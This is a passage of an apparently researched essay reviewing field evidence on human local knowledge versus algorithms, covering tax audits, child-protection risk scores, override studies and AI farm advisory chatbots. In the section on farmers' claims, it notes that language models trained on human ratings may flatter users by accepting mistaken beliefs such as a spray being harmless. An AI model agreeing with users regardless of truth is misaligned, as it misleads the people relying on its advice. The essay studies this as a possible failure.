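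The experiment changed both the number of visits and how they were chosen, so Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects. They estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The regulator concentrated on the plants it thought dirtiest, which might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants could expect less than one. Even so, Duflo and colleagues judged its information about pollution to be poor, and found that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

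Ferreira and Cermeño León group this study with the Senegalese audits and their own as cases where officials held relevant information that the data did not fully capture. It supports that point, but an official needs only some relevant knowledge to beat a random draw. The study does not show whether the Indian inspectors would have beaten a risk score or a sensor on each chimney.

### Why the verdicts differ

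| Experiment | Task | Who normally decides | What the replacement had to go on | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal, audits | Selecting firms | Skilled tax inspectors | Tax, customs and contract records, but no evidence of past evasion | Inspectors |
| Senegal, Dakar property | Measuring value | Temporary staff with four days' training | 4,916 expert valuations | Algorithm |
| Peru, cases | Matching cases to analysts | Team leaders | Complexity, deadlines and available time, but nothing on skill | Managers, narrowly |
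| India, inspections | Selecting plants | The regulator's staff | Nothing, since the choice was random | The regulator |

Skill explains part of the pattern. Senegal's tax administration took part in both experiments there, but with different staff. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the audit inspectors as highly skilled, while the officials who valued houses were beginners. Even the beginners were most useful with cheap housing, where they had some experience. Scott's harbour pilot had the same kind of advantage, which was also limited to what he knew.

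Knebelmann and colleagues stress another difference: whether the algorithm had correct answers to learn from. The Dakar algorithm had thousands, but the audit score had none, because its designers could not observe evasion before the audits and based its warning signs on international practice instead. A lack of answers cannot be the whole explanation, since the random forest did learn from audit results and still gained only moderately. Most of those results also came from firms that inspectors or the risk score had picked, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

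Studies of tax data from other countries show ways around this. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained their algorithms on Pakistani tax returns from years when the government assigned audits entirely at random, so nobody's judgement had filtered the examples. In Italy, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, used past audits rather than a field trial to estimate that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. This is compatible with the Senegalese result, because the proposal keeps most of the officials' choices, and inspectors can choose better than an algorithm overall while still making some choices that an algorithm would improve.

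The kind of task matters as well. Valuing a house is a measurement that depends mostly on size and location. Satellites can supply most of that information, and an owner who learns the formula cannot change either fact. Choosing whom to audit means searching for something people are hiding, and firms write much of the data themselves. A clever evader tries to look ordinary, which defeats a score that looks for oddities. Matching cases to analysts requires facts about both, and Peru's algorithm had facts only about the cases. In terms of boundary regret, the managers' knowledge was valuable because it changed who should get a case.

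Four experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the conditions changed together. In the only place where the algorithm had correct answers to learn from, the officials were also beginners and the task was measurement. A cleaner test would have senior tax inspectors value houses, or would train an audit score on a large random sample of audits and compare it with inspectors in the same office.

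Of the three, the supply of right answers probably matters most to a government deciding whether to trust its officials, and it bears on the other two. Before the assessors' visits, nobody could have known that officials were valuing expensive houses at a quarter of their worth, and the administration's own supervisors had not noticed. Officials in Dakar and managers in Peru both used private information, and they may have felt equally sure of it. Independently checked samples showed that the officials were mostly wrong and the managers probably right. In Dakar, the sample was about an eighth of the size of the area it helped to value.

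### What simple algorithms show about capable ones

None of these experiments used anything like a current frontier model. Dakar's formula was a regression, the audit score added up warning signs, Peru's system combined shuffling with an optimiser, and India used a lottery. The results therefore do not show that officials can outperform today's AI at choosing audits or assigning cases. Valuing property did not require advanced AI, since a formula with little more than size and location was enough.

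The reasons for these results also apply to an AI planner, but greater capability would affect each reason differently. Peru's algorithm failed because its data left out the analysts' experience. A capable model with access to the staff records could have used that information and asked team leaders about anything the records didn't cover. More than 60 per cent of the managers' analysts had joined the unit that same year, so much of what the managers knew about them was only a few months old and perhaps easy to state. But the agency's instructions would still matter, because a model told to divide the cases equally might follow that instruction just as closely as the old algorithm did.

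Judging by the random forest, a stronger program working on the same audit records would probably gain little. The random forest is an imperfect guide, because it learned from a limited number of audits and only from data already in tables. A language model could also read old audit reports, invoices and letters, which might contain much of what makes inspectors suspicious, but not what an inspector noticed on a visit and never wrote down. How long the inspectors' advantage lasts would depend on how much of it comes from documents and how much from unrecorded observations, which nobody has measured.

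In Dakar a capable model could correct the officials' data entry, for instance by identifying a building's cladding from a photograph, but it would still need somebody to supply local prices. When Knebelmann and colleagues fitted their formula only to properties outside the neighbourhoods they were valuing, it could not use neighbourhood effects. It still outperformed the officials, but it was much less precise than it was with those effects.

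## Do people use their local knowledge when they can overrule the system?

In Senegal, Peru and India, researchers compared officials with an algorithm or a lottery that took over part of their work. Many organisations instead show people an algorithm's output and let them decide, hoping for complementarity, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. This requires people to have information the system lacks, notice when it matters and otherwise accept good advice. Child protection teams in Colorado seem to have managed this, but people in several other jobs overruled good advice and made their results worse.

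### A score that left out the phone call

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teachers, police officers, doctors and others phone the county's hotline when they fear for a child. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss the new reports and choose about 30 per cent of the families to investigate.

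The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted how likely the county was to place the child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 to 48 per cent at a score of 20. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past dealings with child protection, and it used no information from the new phone call. Workers were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

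Children whose teams could see the score had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with abuse and neglect. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100. An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a gap that chance alone would produce about 5 times in 100.

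Teams with the score made better choices about which families to investigate, but they did not do this by following the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when teams had no score, and the children whom teams decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards. Teams investigated as many families as before, and a high score did not make a visit more likely.

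Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. When teams had the score, their discussion notes more often contained words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

The county left workers to assess the current concern partly because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that calculated the score. The agency also wanted a narrow score, to remind workers that their own expertise mattered. Trainers used examples to show why the score could not decide a case by itself. State law requires a visit after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record and therefore a low score. A family with a long record may score high, but the county should not investigate if the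 new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills argue that giving an algorithm more data is not always better when a person makes the final decision. The trial did not test this, because no team worked with a score based on more data. A current language model could read the caller's account, and a score that used the account might predict harm better. But workers would find it harder to tell whether the score already reflected what they had just heard, and they might count that information twice or not at all.

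The law also did not allow the score alone to decide for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how well it would have done. They assumed that the county would have investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They also assumed that children whom workers had visited, but the score would have passed over, would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the score. For children whom only the score would have picked, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit. Workers using the score did better than the score alone at every realistic value, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

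A second comparison gives better evidence about the workers' judgement. Among children who had the top score of 20 but got no visit, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams had decided without seeing the score, and 0.1 above when they had seen it. Teams that knowingly overrode a high score therefore seem to have had good reasons on the whole, and a rule forcing them to investigate every such child would have gained little.

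### When the score was wrong

A programming fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how workers respond to wrong scores. The county's hotline began using a similar 20-point score in August 2016. For a time, some database queries returned zero when they should have found past records, so the screen showed the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

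Workers largely made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The visits usually supported their decision to investigate the reports with scores that were too low. The agency offered services to more than half of those families it visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

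Workers mostly did not correct scores that were too high. At most score levels, they visited families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. The exception was the top of the scale, where the tool marked some cases as mandatory investigations and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline. There, they investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the fault had marked by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all marked cases.

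De-Arteaga and colleagues found this difference surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that an alarming detail in a phone call gives a worker a stronger reason to investigate despite a low score than the absence of alarming details gives to dismiss a high one. Workers may also fear missing an abused child more than making a needless visit, although a needless investigation can also be traumatic for a family.

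The workers may not have needed private information to succeed. They could open the same records that the tool had misread, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. The study is good evidence that people can catch a planner's errors if they have their own access to the facts, but weaker evidence that these workers knew things no database contained. It also treats the recalculated score as correct, though the workers may sometimes have had good reason to disagree with that too.

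### Overrides that did harm

A company that sells replacement car parts used an algorithm to suggest slow-selling products for its stores to drop, and its buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. In a trial covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores for a year and ignored them in others chosen at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that the overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent.

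For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. The algorithm forecast sales from each product's history, local car registrations and the weather, but a new part has no history. Dealers do the repairs while a car is under warranty and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. Buyers talk to those manufacturers all the time. The buyers' private information was easy to put into words, but the algorithm's designers had no data feed that supplied it.

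For older parts, the buyers had little to add to years of sales data, but they overruled the algorithm anyway. Since most of the company's parts were older, the losses from these overrides outweighed the gains from overrides on new parts. The company would have been right to disregard its buyers on older parts, but not on new ones, where they had knowledge to contribute. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest letting buyers choose which products to stock and using the algorithm to distribute them among stores.

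Hiring managers can make the same kind of mistake. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could make an exception and hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. A manager may have been right about a particular applicant, but overall the exceptions reflected bias or error more than insight. The firms did not assign exceptions at random, so this evidence is less direct than that from the car-parts trial.

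Radiologists more clearly have extra information, because they can read a patient's clinical history as well as the X-ray. Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues tested how well radiologists combined their own judgement with an AI's predictions, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

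How much an AI's report should change a person's judgement depends on whether it rests on evidence the person has already used. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The chance rises to 80 per cent. The AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If it found something else, such as a second sign in another part of the lung, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, but if it responded to the same shadow, the chance is still 80 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* treats what the AI adds to the person's existing knowledge as one of the two main forces that decide whether its help improves decisions.

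Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found much the same in later work on fact-checking. People underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. Once cases were divided this way, showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. That policy is risky for a planner with gaps in its local knowledge, since the AI may be confident because it lacks a fact that only the person knows.

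### The average result

A wider survey of complementarity, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is a hard test, because an organisation often does not know beforehand whether its staff or its software is better.

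The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. In one set of experiments, people sorting bird pictures were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When similar participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

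As an AI system improves, a worker's overrides can start to do more harm than good, even if her judgment stays the same. Suppose she catches 40 per cent of the system's mistakes and wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its correct recommendations. If the system is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, she fixes 40 and spoils 27, a net gain of 13. If a better system is wrong in only 20, she fixes 8 and spoils 29, a net loss of 21. Her overrides help only if the system is wrong in more than about 7 per cent of cases. This count treats all mistakes alike. If the 8 mistakes she fixes would have left fields to flood, and the 29 she introduces only delay sowing by a few days, her overrides may still be worth having.

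A newer synthesis suggests that generative AI has not changed the general pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier survey. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure comes from the small minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, as in Colorado, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

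People may also do badly in these experiments because they rarely get a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 survey and found only 10 in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. When participants got this feedback and the AI explained its advice, the combination tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, it did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The estimated gain rests on few results and could be zero, and no experiment had compared people with and without feedback.

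If feedback does matter, some local experts are better placed than others. A buyer who keeps a part on the shelf soon sees whether it sells, but a social worker who decides against a visit may never hear what happened to the child.

These averages don't directly show how people use private information, because the 2024 survey did not sort its experiments by whether participants had any. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake sees the same text as the AI, so they have much less to add than a buyer who has just talked to a supplier.

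### Splitting the difference

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, looked at how people combine a forecast with something only they know. They asked participants online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and they gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had useful private information. In symbols,

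final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction,

with a w that stays the same from case to case. The habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

Suppose a baker has a program that correctly forecasts ordinary demand at 100 loaves a day, while she usually guesses 80. On Friday she knows that the school fair will sell another 40 loaves, so she forecasts 120. On Saturday she knows nothing special and forecasts 80. If she always averages her forecast with the program's, she bakes 110 loaves on Friday, when she needs 140, and 90 on Saturday, when she needs 100. She adjusts the program's forecast too little when she has local knowledge and too much when she has none.

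She can solve her problem by starting from the program's 100 loaves and changing that number only for the fair. No fixed weight on the program's number would work, because she would be 40 loaves short on Friday if she trusted the program completely, though right on Saturday, and 20 short on both days if she trusted only herself. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tried to teach participants to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and this cut prediction error by 34 per cent.

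Telling participants which facts the algorithm used also cut error by 25 per cent, even when they could not see how it used them. This fits the Colorado trial, where workers got no explanation of individual scores but knew that the scores summed up a family's history and left out the call. The baker needs to know whether the program has a school calendar, because if it does, adding 40 loaves would count the fair twice.

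### What an override log can reveal

Many systems keep a log of what they recommended and what people did instead. A planner that wants to find out what people know might start there. But Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by facts that such a log usually lacks, namely what the person thought before seeing the advice and what turned out to be true. The four cases in which the person and the AI at first disagree look like this:

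| Person's first view | AI's advice | Final decision | Effect | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person corrects the AI | Override |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person spoils good advice | Override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gives up a correct view | Acceptance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrects the person | Acceptance |

If people never depart from advice they agree with, a person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only when the first row happens more often than the second. The log doesn't distinguish between them. The first row includes what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases. A formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction.

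A log of overrides can still show where to investigate. If farmers in one valley keep sowing later than a planner advises, while farmers elsewhere follow its advice, then probably either the planner is missing something about the valley or the farmers share a mistaken habit. The car-parts company could have seen from its records that buyers kept new parts on the shelves, but it needed the trial to learn that they were right about the new parts and wrong about most of the old ones.

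At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets most prices, and managers who follow fashion closely can offer a bigger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company ranked these overrides by their expected profit relative to the algorithm's price, then blocked them for randomly chosen groups of products. In the first experiment, which included only the lower half of the ranking, blocking overrides raised profits. In the second, which covered 650,000 products, blocking all overrides made no significant difference overall, but blocking those in the upper half lowered profits.

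A profitable override does not prove that a manager had local knowledge. Huelden and colleagues think some overrides helped because managers could change prices beyond the algorithm's safety limits. Each experiment also lasted only about two weeks, so it may have missed the later benefits of a discount meant to clear unsold stock. A county could hardly block visits to children at random to measure their effects.

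The size of an override is also a poor guide to the knowledge behind it. The baker's log would show 10 loaves above the program's forecast on Friday and 10 below it on Saturday. The two entries look equally important, although the first rests on a fact and the second on a bad guess. The log would not show that she knew about 40 extra loaves.

The case in the third row of the table leaves no trace, and it may become more common as systems improve. In seven datasets from medical practice, Campagner and colleagues found signs of a "dominance trap", in which doctors stopped correcting an AI that was much stronger than they were. In a log, this would appear as a drop in overrides, which a manager could easily take as proof that the doctors had nothing to add.

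A better log would record the person's view before the system's advice appears. The Colorado teams already read out the caller's account before looking up the score, so they could have noted a provisional decision then. The log would also record the person's reason separately from the number. If the baker types "school fair, 40 more", someone can check on Friday evening whether she was right.

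## Do AI advisers to farmers, cities and governments discount local knowledge?

The baker knew roughly what information her program lacked, and she decided how many loaves to bake. Someone who phones an AI service about a sick crop also makes her own decision, but she may not know which facts about her field the system has. When an AI helps to plan a district, the residents have even less control, because officials act on the advice.

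An AI adviser can fail to use local knowledge because it lacks a fact that local people know, doesn't ask for it, or gives it too little weight when told. Only the last is discounting in the strict sense, although a planner that never asks can do the same harm. Most of the evidence is about what models know and when they ask, and much less is about how they weigh what people tell them.

### How a farm chatbot builds an answer

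*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services that organisations built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with Gates Foundation money. All five work in much the same way. In the paper's example, a woman in Embu County, Kenya, phones and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. One program turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. The system classifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, so it fetches a forecast. A language model then looks up planting advice in a collection of documents and writes a reply that fits the forecast. She hears the reply in Swahili five to eight seconds after asking.

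| Step | What the system uses | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and translate | The farmer's voice | Local words for crops, pests and practices |
| Sort the question | Crop and type of problem | Any fact that fits no category |
| Fetch data | Forecasts, soil maps, market prices | Differences between neighbouring fields |
| Search documents | Manuals from institutes and ministries | Practices that nobody wrote down |
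| Write the answer | All of the above | A remark that the model gives too little weight |

The system gets the farmer's own knowledge only through her question. The caller in Embu has noticed that the rains are late but doesn't mention it, and the forecast largely makes up for that. But no forecast would show that one of her fields stays damp for a week after the others have dried out.

Speech recognition and translation errors distort some of what farmers do tell AI advisers. Collis and colleagues found that leading translation systems took some spellings of the Hindi word for unhusked rice to mean "money". Another system transcribed a farmer's pronunciation of "mushroom" as the word for mosquitoes and retrieved the wrong advice. Better speech models should fix most such errors in widely spoken languages. Gikuyu, which many Kenyan farmers speak, is harder because it has no standard spelling,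 and translation programs gave very different results depending on which accent marks the transcript used.

Each team in the project gathered dozens of documents, sometimes more than 100, mostly from research institutes and government agencies, and had qualified staff check them. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot launched by the Indian state of Maharashtra, also searches material from research institutes and the national agriculture department. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that the chatbot has been downloaded more than 3 million times and tailors its answers to the farmer's village or district. In such systems, "local" usually means the official recommendation for an area, which may be good advice but is not the same as what people there have learned for themselves.

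The system that Fanuel and colleagues built for North Carolina shows how far location alone can take a planner. It ranks each document by

score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × 1/(1 + d),

where relevance measures how closely the text matches the question, d is the scaled distance between the farmer and the area the document covers, and α sets how much distance counts. Suppose α is 0.5. A guide to the farmer's own area (d = 0) with a relevance of 0.70 scores 0.85. A guide from further away (d = 1) with a relevance of 0.95 scores about 0.73, so the local guide wins. The system invented fewer facts than general models did, by 10 to 20 per cent, on a test of 160 questions.

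But two neighbours who ask the same question will get the same documents, even if only one of their fields floods. Distance is also only a rough guide to similarity. A hill farmer may learn more from trials on similar hills in the next state than from advice for the valley below her, but the formula gives the distant trials a lower score.

### Does the model lack the knowledge?

Some researchers say that AI advisers do discount local knowledge. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) says that models without special training give generic advice that lacks regional detail. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, one expert sees a "huge risk" that models will overlook the Indigenous and little-used crops that many small farmers grow. Both judgements are plausible, but neither shows how often the missing knowledge would have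 changed a farmer's decision.

Collis and colleagues wrote 114 questions with agronomists from Kenya and India, put them to several language models and asked agronomists to rate the answers. The agronomists rated the models very highly, and the differences between the models' ratings were not statistically significant.

The test used questions with one right answer because they are easier to mark. The team found it hard to write non-trivial ones, since the right advice often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and which supplies she can buy. A test with fixed answers therefore tends to measure knowledge that applies everywhere. The models seem to know general agronomy well, but the test could not show how well they advise on a particular plot.

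A system can also have the right document and use the wrong one. KrishokTech, an experimental adviser for farmers in Bangladesh, searches about 2,100 passages from official guidance. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) gave it 400 deliberately difficult questions, with slang, dialect or vague descriptions of disease. For 146 of them, the five passages it found included at least one about a different crop. Telling the search which crop the farmer meant reduced this only to 121. A filter that discarded passages about other crops reduced it to zero, although a manual check of 30 lists of passages found four that included crops the filter didn't recognise, such as carrot.

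A well-known farming loss in 2026 came from this more ordinary kind of error. According to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, named Wu asked a chatbot how to deal with weeds and pests among his sesame. He mixed the chemicals it recommended and sprayed the whole field, and nearly 25 acres of seedlings died. One of the chemicals kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant. The chatbot could have avoided this without knowing anything about Wu's land, because the fact is in any guide to the herbicide. This one case doesn't show how common such errors are.

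TechRadar does not quote Wu's question, so he may not have named the crop. If he didn't, the chatbot also failed to ask for the one local fact it needed.

### Does it ask?

Most of the facts that Collis and colleagues list as missing, such as last year's crop, are easy to put into words, so a planner could get them by asking.

AI advisers to farmers often seem not to get the local knowledge they need. The consultancy 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users of five farm advice services, and half of those who had not acted on the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize. An app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa, but recommends a spray she can't afford. If the app had asked about her budget, it might have suggested a cheaper treatment. The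 survey doesn't show whether the real services failed to ask about budgets, had nothing cheaper to suggest, or recommended the best option to people who had no money.

*MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether AI models ask for information they lack, using a benchmark built from an American service through which the public puts questions to university experts. The models were given part of a conversation and chose whether to answer or ask for more information. Asking was the right choice if an essential fact was missing. GPT-4o, the best of the six models tested, chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 65.5 per cent.

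When the researchers gave a simple rule a list of what was known and what was missing, it chose correctly 98 per cent of the time. A high score was almost guaranteed, since the missing facts determine the right choice, but it suggests that the hard part is noticing that something is missing, not deciding what to do about it. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the people asking questions were American gardeners, so the models' scores are a poor guide to how current models would treat a Kenyan bean farmer.

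KrishokTech uses a fixed rule, not the model, to decide when to ask a farmer which crop she means. If she asks for a treatment without naming a crop, the rule stops the system before it searches and shows her a list of crops to choose from. Among 200 real questions from Bangladeshi farmers, the rule stopped all 30 that named no crop and let the other 170 through. It would also have stopped Wu's chatbot if he had not mentioned the sesame. The system also compares photographs with text, and it asked for confirmation in 453 of 454 cases where the two seemed to refer to different crops, although 400 of those cases were artificial.

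*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes an Indian chatbot, Krishi Sathi, that goes further by gathering several details over a conversation before it answers. Both systems ask only about things their designers thought of. The rice farmer could answer every question without mentioning her neighbour's sluice. An open question at the end, such as "Is there anything unusual about this field?", would give her a chance to mention it. Another approach is to train the model to work out what to ask.

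### Does it give the farmer's word enough weight?

The closest thing to a direct measurement also comes from *MIRAGE*. Many of its questions involve identifying a plant, insect or disease in a photograph. Dongre and colleagues tested models with and without the date and the asker's location, which experts use to narrow down the possibilities. Including these details raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, but slightly lowered it for some others.

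Dongre and colleagues suggest that the models treated the facts as irrelevant or distracting. Alternatively, a date and a place may add little when the photograph is clear. The study didn't measure how much the same facts improved the experts' own answers, so we can't tell from it how large the gain should have been. The facts in the study were also attached to the question by a computer. When a farmer makes a claim about her own field, an AI adviser must also decide whether to believe her.

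Language models may instead give farmers' claims too much weight. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, points out that developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained this way may accept whatever a farmer says, including a mistaken belief that a spray is harmless. Like discounting what she knows, this would be a failure to weigh her knowledge by its reliability.

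A controlled test could separate these faults. Researchers would write one set of question pairs that differ only in a true local fact that changes the best advice, and a second set that differ only in a remark that sounds relevant but should change nothing. A system that discounts local knowledge would give the same advice for both questions in a pair from the first set. One that goes along with whatever the user says would change its advice in the second set too. Conversations like those behind *MIRAGE* could supply the cases, since in some of them the expert changed the advice after the asker added a new fact. None of the farm studies described above ran such a test, so they do not show whether models prefer textbook advice to a farmer's sound local practice.

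Some systems are designed to exclude certain local knowledge. KrishokTech's last step deletes any sentence that contains a dose unless official guidance supports it and the amount falls within the official range. In a test, it removed 114 of 118 deliberately wrong doses and none of the correct ones. If a farmer had found that a dose below the official range works on her land, the system could not recommend it to her. Disregarding her finding is probably justified, since an overdose can poison people and the system has no way to check what she found. But however many farmers report the same thing, the system will keep recommending the official dose until somebody changes the guidance.

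Developers also build preferences into how they score success. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a design for Ghana, sends some of the model's advice to local experts for checking, which is a promising way to bring in field knowledge. It reports a score of 0.94 for compliance with official policy in simulated use. Recommending a sound local practice that departs from policy would lower that score.

*Agri-SAGE* (2026) advises on maize in the Indian state of Karnataka and tests its advice in a computer model of crop growth, using ten years of weather. It compares the results with the region's official package of practices, which sets fixed sowing dates and fertiliser doses, and uses that package to represent what local farmers do. Real farmers often move their sowing date when the rain comes late, so the comparison cannot show whether a system that beats the fixed schedule does better than good farmers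 or only matches what they already do.

### What farm trials can show

Large randomised trials are under way, mostly of FarmerChat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green with more than a million users. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) is a registered trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Farmers in half of the villages get the app, and the trial runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs until December 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* is a trial of how AI advice affects fertiliser use in 240 maize-growing villages in Nigeria.

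Until those trials have results, the evidence consists mainly of surveys and developers' own figures. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* found that most of 450 Kenyan users trusted FarmerChat's guidance. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports that 70 per cent of farmers applied its recommendations within 30 days. A survey of how many farmers followed advice counts those who followed bad advice as successes. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Virtual Agronomist, a similar tool, raised profits by up to 4.7 times, but cites no comparison with similar farms that lacked it.

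The trials have a milder form of the same weakness. The Kenyan trial's main outcomes include "adoption of good agricultural practices", while yields and income are secondary. If the app recommended early sowing and a farmer ignored it because her field floods in early April, she would be counted as failing to adopt a good practice, although she was right. Her harvest would reflect this, but the trial compares averages across villages, so the benefit of one farmer's decision would be hard to detect. The researchers could learn more by asking farmers who rejected advice why they did so, then comparing their harvests with those of neighbours who followed it.

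Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early user tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya that looked at whether advice fits a farmer's budget, labour and local shops. Farmers engaged most with specific advice about their crop's stage of growth and the local weather. They trusted advice more when it agreed with their own experience. That could mean they recognise good advice, or only that they prefer advice that confirms what they already think.

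A chatbot that knows nothing about a particular field may still improve on the advice many farmers get now, even if it would do worse than an experienced adviser who walked the field. Pethe reports that government advisers reach only about 10 per cent of India's farm households, and that Kenya has about one adviser for every 5,000 farmers. Many other farmers rely on dealers, who earn money from the products they recommend.

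### City layouts and simulated residents

Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, recalls in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using AI to Build Shared Context for Governing* that he opened a new park in the 1990s and heard complaints instead of praise. The designers had put the basketball courts on the side where older residents lived, so those residents heard the noise at night. They could easily have explained the problem before construction began.

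A program that designs neighbourhoods would make the same mistake if its score left out noise. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a program to lay out land uses and roads, one piece at a time. It learned by trial and error to raise a score that measured access to services, green space and traffic. Its plans scored higher than those of human planners, but the score did not include residents' sleep. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that hard optimisation can push whatever the score omits to its lowest level.

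In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) had one language model play a planner and others play residents with different ages, families and needs. The simulated residents discussed a draft plan and the planner revised it. For two real districts of Beijing, the revised plans did well on measures of satisfaction and inclusion. The satisfaction measured was that of the simulated residents, so the result depends on how well they represented the people who live there.

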